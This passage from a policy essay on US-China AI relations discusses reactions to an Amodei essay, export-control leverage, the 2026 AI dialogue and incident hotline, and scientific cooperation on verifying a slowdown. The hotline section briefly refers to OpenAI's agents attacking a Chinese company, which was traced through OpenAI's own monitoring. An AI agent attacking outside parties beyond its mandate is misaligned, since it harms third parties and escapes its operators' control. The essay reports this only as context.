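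Other Chinese reactions were milder. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said threat narratives and hostile competition would only disrupt global AI governance, according to 世界新聞網's *美大佬喊「AI煞車」 環時：新冷戰劇本 為遏制中國發展*. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Global Times, thought the essay showed both that AI's risks were growing and that Amodei was still hostile to China. Someone with Hu's view could reject the export controls and still want an agreement on safety.

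Chinese suspicion of Anthropic's motives predates the essay. In June 2026 the company published a report on AI that builds its own successors. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes the report as a call for laboratories to slow or temporarily pause frontier research, and points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to list its shares only days earlier.

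Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, objects to Amodei's language more than to his policies. He accepts that the case for export controls may be sound, but thinks China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". He cites a study that found that describing an adversary negatively makes the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. He acknowledges that the study was about public opinion. Political leaders often negotiate with governments they have insulted.

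A large lead could also frighten Beijing. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American programme before the advantage became permanent. The warning is not evidence that China plans to do either, but it identifies a risk that Anthropic's argument leaves out.

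Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay appeared. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers, and said he wanted the United States to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins". David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, said OpenAI and Anthropic were free to slow down on their own if they really thought their models were dangerous, 观察者网 reports.

Amodei and Trump agree that China mustn't catch up, yet Trump gave the American lead as a reason to keep going. This is some evidence against Anthropic's claim that a lead makes governments more willing to take care. Anthropic could reply that a lead of a few months is too short to test the claim, and that a president with a two-year lead might feel safe enough to slow down. That is possible, but a president who believes that the winner takes everything has little reason to give up any part of even a long lead.

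Salib thinks Beijing won't sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. Trade limits are one possible source of leverage for Washington, which could threaten to tighten them if China refused to slow down, or promise to loosen them if China agreed and accepted inspections.

Threats are risky because China can retaliate, as it has with rare earths. In NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution adds that American data centres need many Chinese components. Promises are less risky, but Beijing would probably most value looser chip controls, which Amodei hasn't offered. A compromise might let China buy more chips to serve customers from data centres that inspectors could monitor. This would help China more with using AI widely than with training frontier models, but inspectors would need a reliable way to tell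 the two uses apart.

### The US-China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in 2024. Reuters reported that they planned to discuss the risks of frontier models again in mid-September 2026, ahead of Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping on 24 September. The day after the summit, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). In its own statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026).

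The next exchange was due by November, but it isn't clear what, if anything, it produced. When Amodei praised the White House at the end of that month, he mentioned the incident hotline and the encouragement of "further cooperation", but no agreement to slow down.

A hotline could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company in July, Beijing might have mistaken the attack for an American government operation. Washington could have used a hotline to explain, but only after OpenAI's monitoring had shown that its own agents were responsible.

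The two governments set up this channel when the American lead was probably no more than several months and one side's newspapers were accusing the other of starting a Cold War. Useful talks therefore don't require a large lead. But neither country had to give anything up to create a hotline, so this is little evidence about harder bargains over inspections or the pace of AI development.

IFP recommends that the two governments use the dialogue more ambitiously, to write joint guidelines for managing the risks of rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement before they need one. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to develop the necessary technical skills together. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Preparing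 for verification doesn't commit either side to slowing down, so it may be easier to agree on than a limit on the pace of AI development.

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would also affect countries that had no part in it. In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) warns that these countries could lose influence over the rules if the two powers treat AI mainly as a contest. They might be more willing to accept a limit on the pace of AI development if their own researchers could check the evidence for it.

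### What scientific exchange could add

Li and Ng defend the movement of people and ideas mainly because it helps research and business. It could also help with verification, because both countries would need to trust the instruments. If American engineers alone designed a device to record what a cluster of chips was doing, Chinese officials would reasonably suspect it was a spying tool, and Americans would suspect the same of a Chinese device. Researchers from both countries could reduce this suspicion by publishing the design and testing it together. They could also agree on how to measure dangerous capabilities. Otherwise, the two governments might sign the same limit but understand it differently.

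Some work of this kind exists, such as Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* and the framework for open models from Concordia AI and Z.AI. Anthropic says that growing numbers of researchers in China's AI laboratories and policy community are concerned about safety, although it doesn't think this concern has yet made safety practices there as good as those in American laboratories. This suggests that scientists in the two countries have enough in common to work together, but it isn't evidence that their work has changed what either government is willing to sign.

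Open models already let one country check another's claims without asking permission, as American government testers did with GLM-5.2. Testers can't do this with a model that a company keeps private, and under a pacing agreement, inspectors would most need to detect secret training runs. Exchange visits wouldn't reveal a secret run either, unless a researcher was willing to talk about it.

Scientific cooperation on nuclear testing helped to establish what outsiders could detect, but it couldn't make either side accept inspectors. In 1958 scientists from the Soviet bloc and the West met in Geneva and agreed on how a network of monitoring stations could detect nuclear explosions. Their governments then argued for years about inspections. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which were the hardest to tell apart from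 earthquakes.

American and Chinese researchers could hold similar meetings on how to count chips or recognise a large training run from outside a data centre. These meetings would reveal less about how to build a better model than ordinary research conferences do, so they would do little to reduce the United States' lead. Amodei's policy would allow them. Stricter visa rules of the kind Li and Ng oppose would make them harder to hold in the United States.
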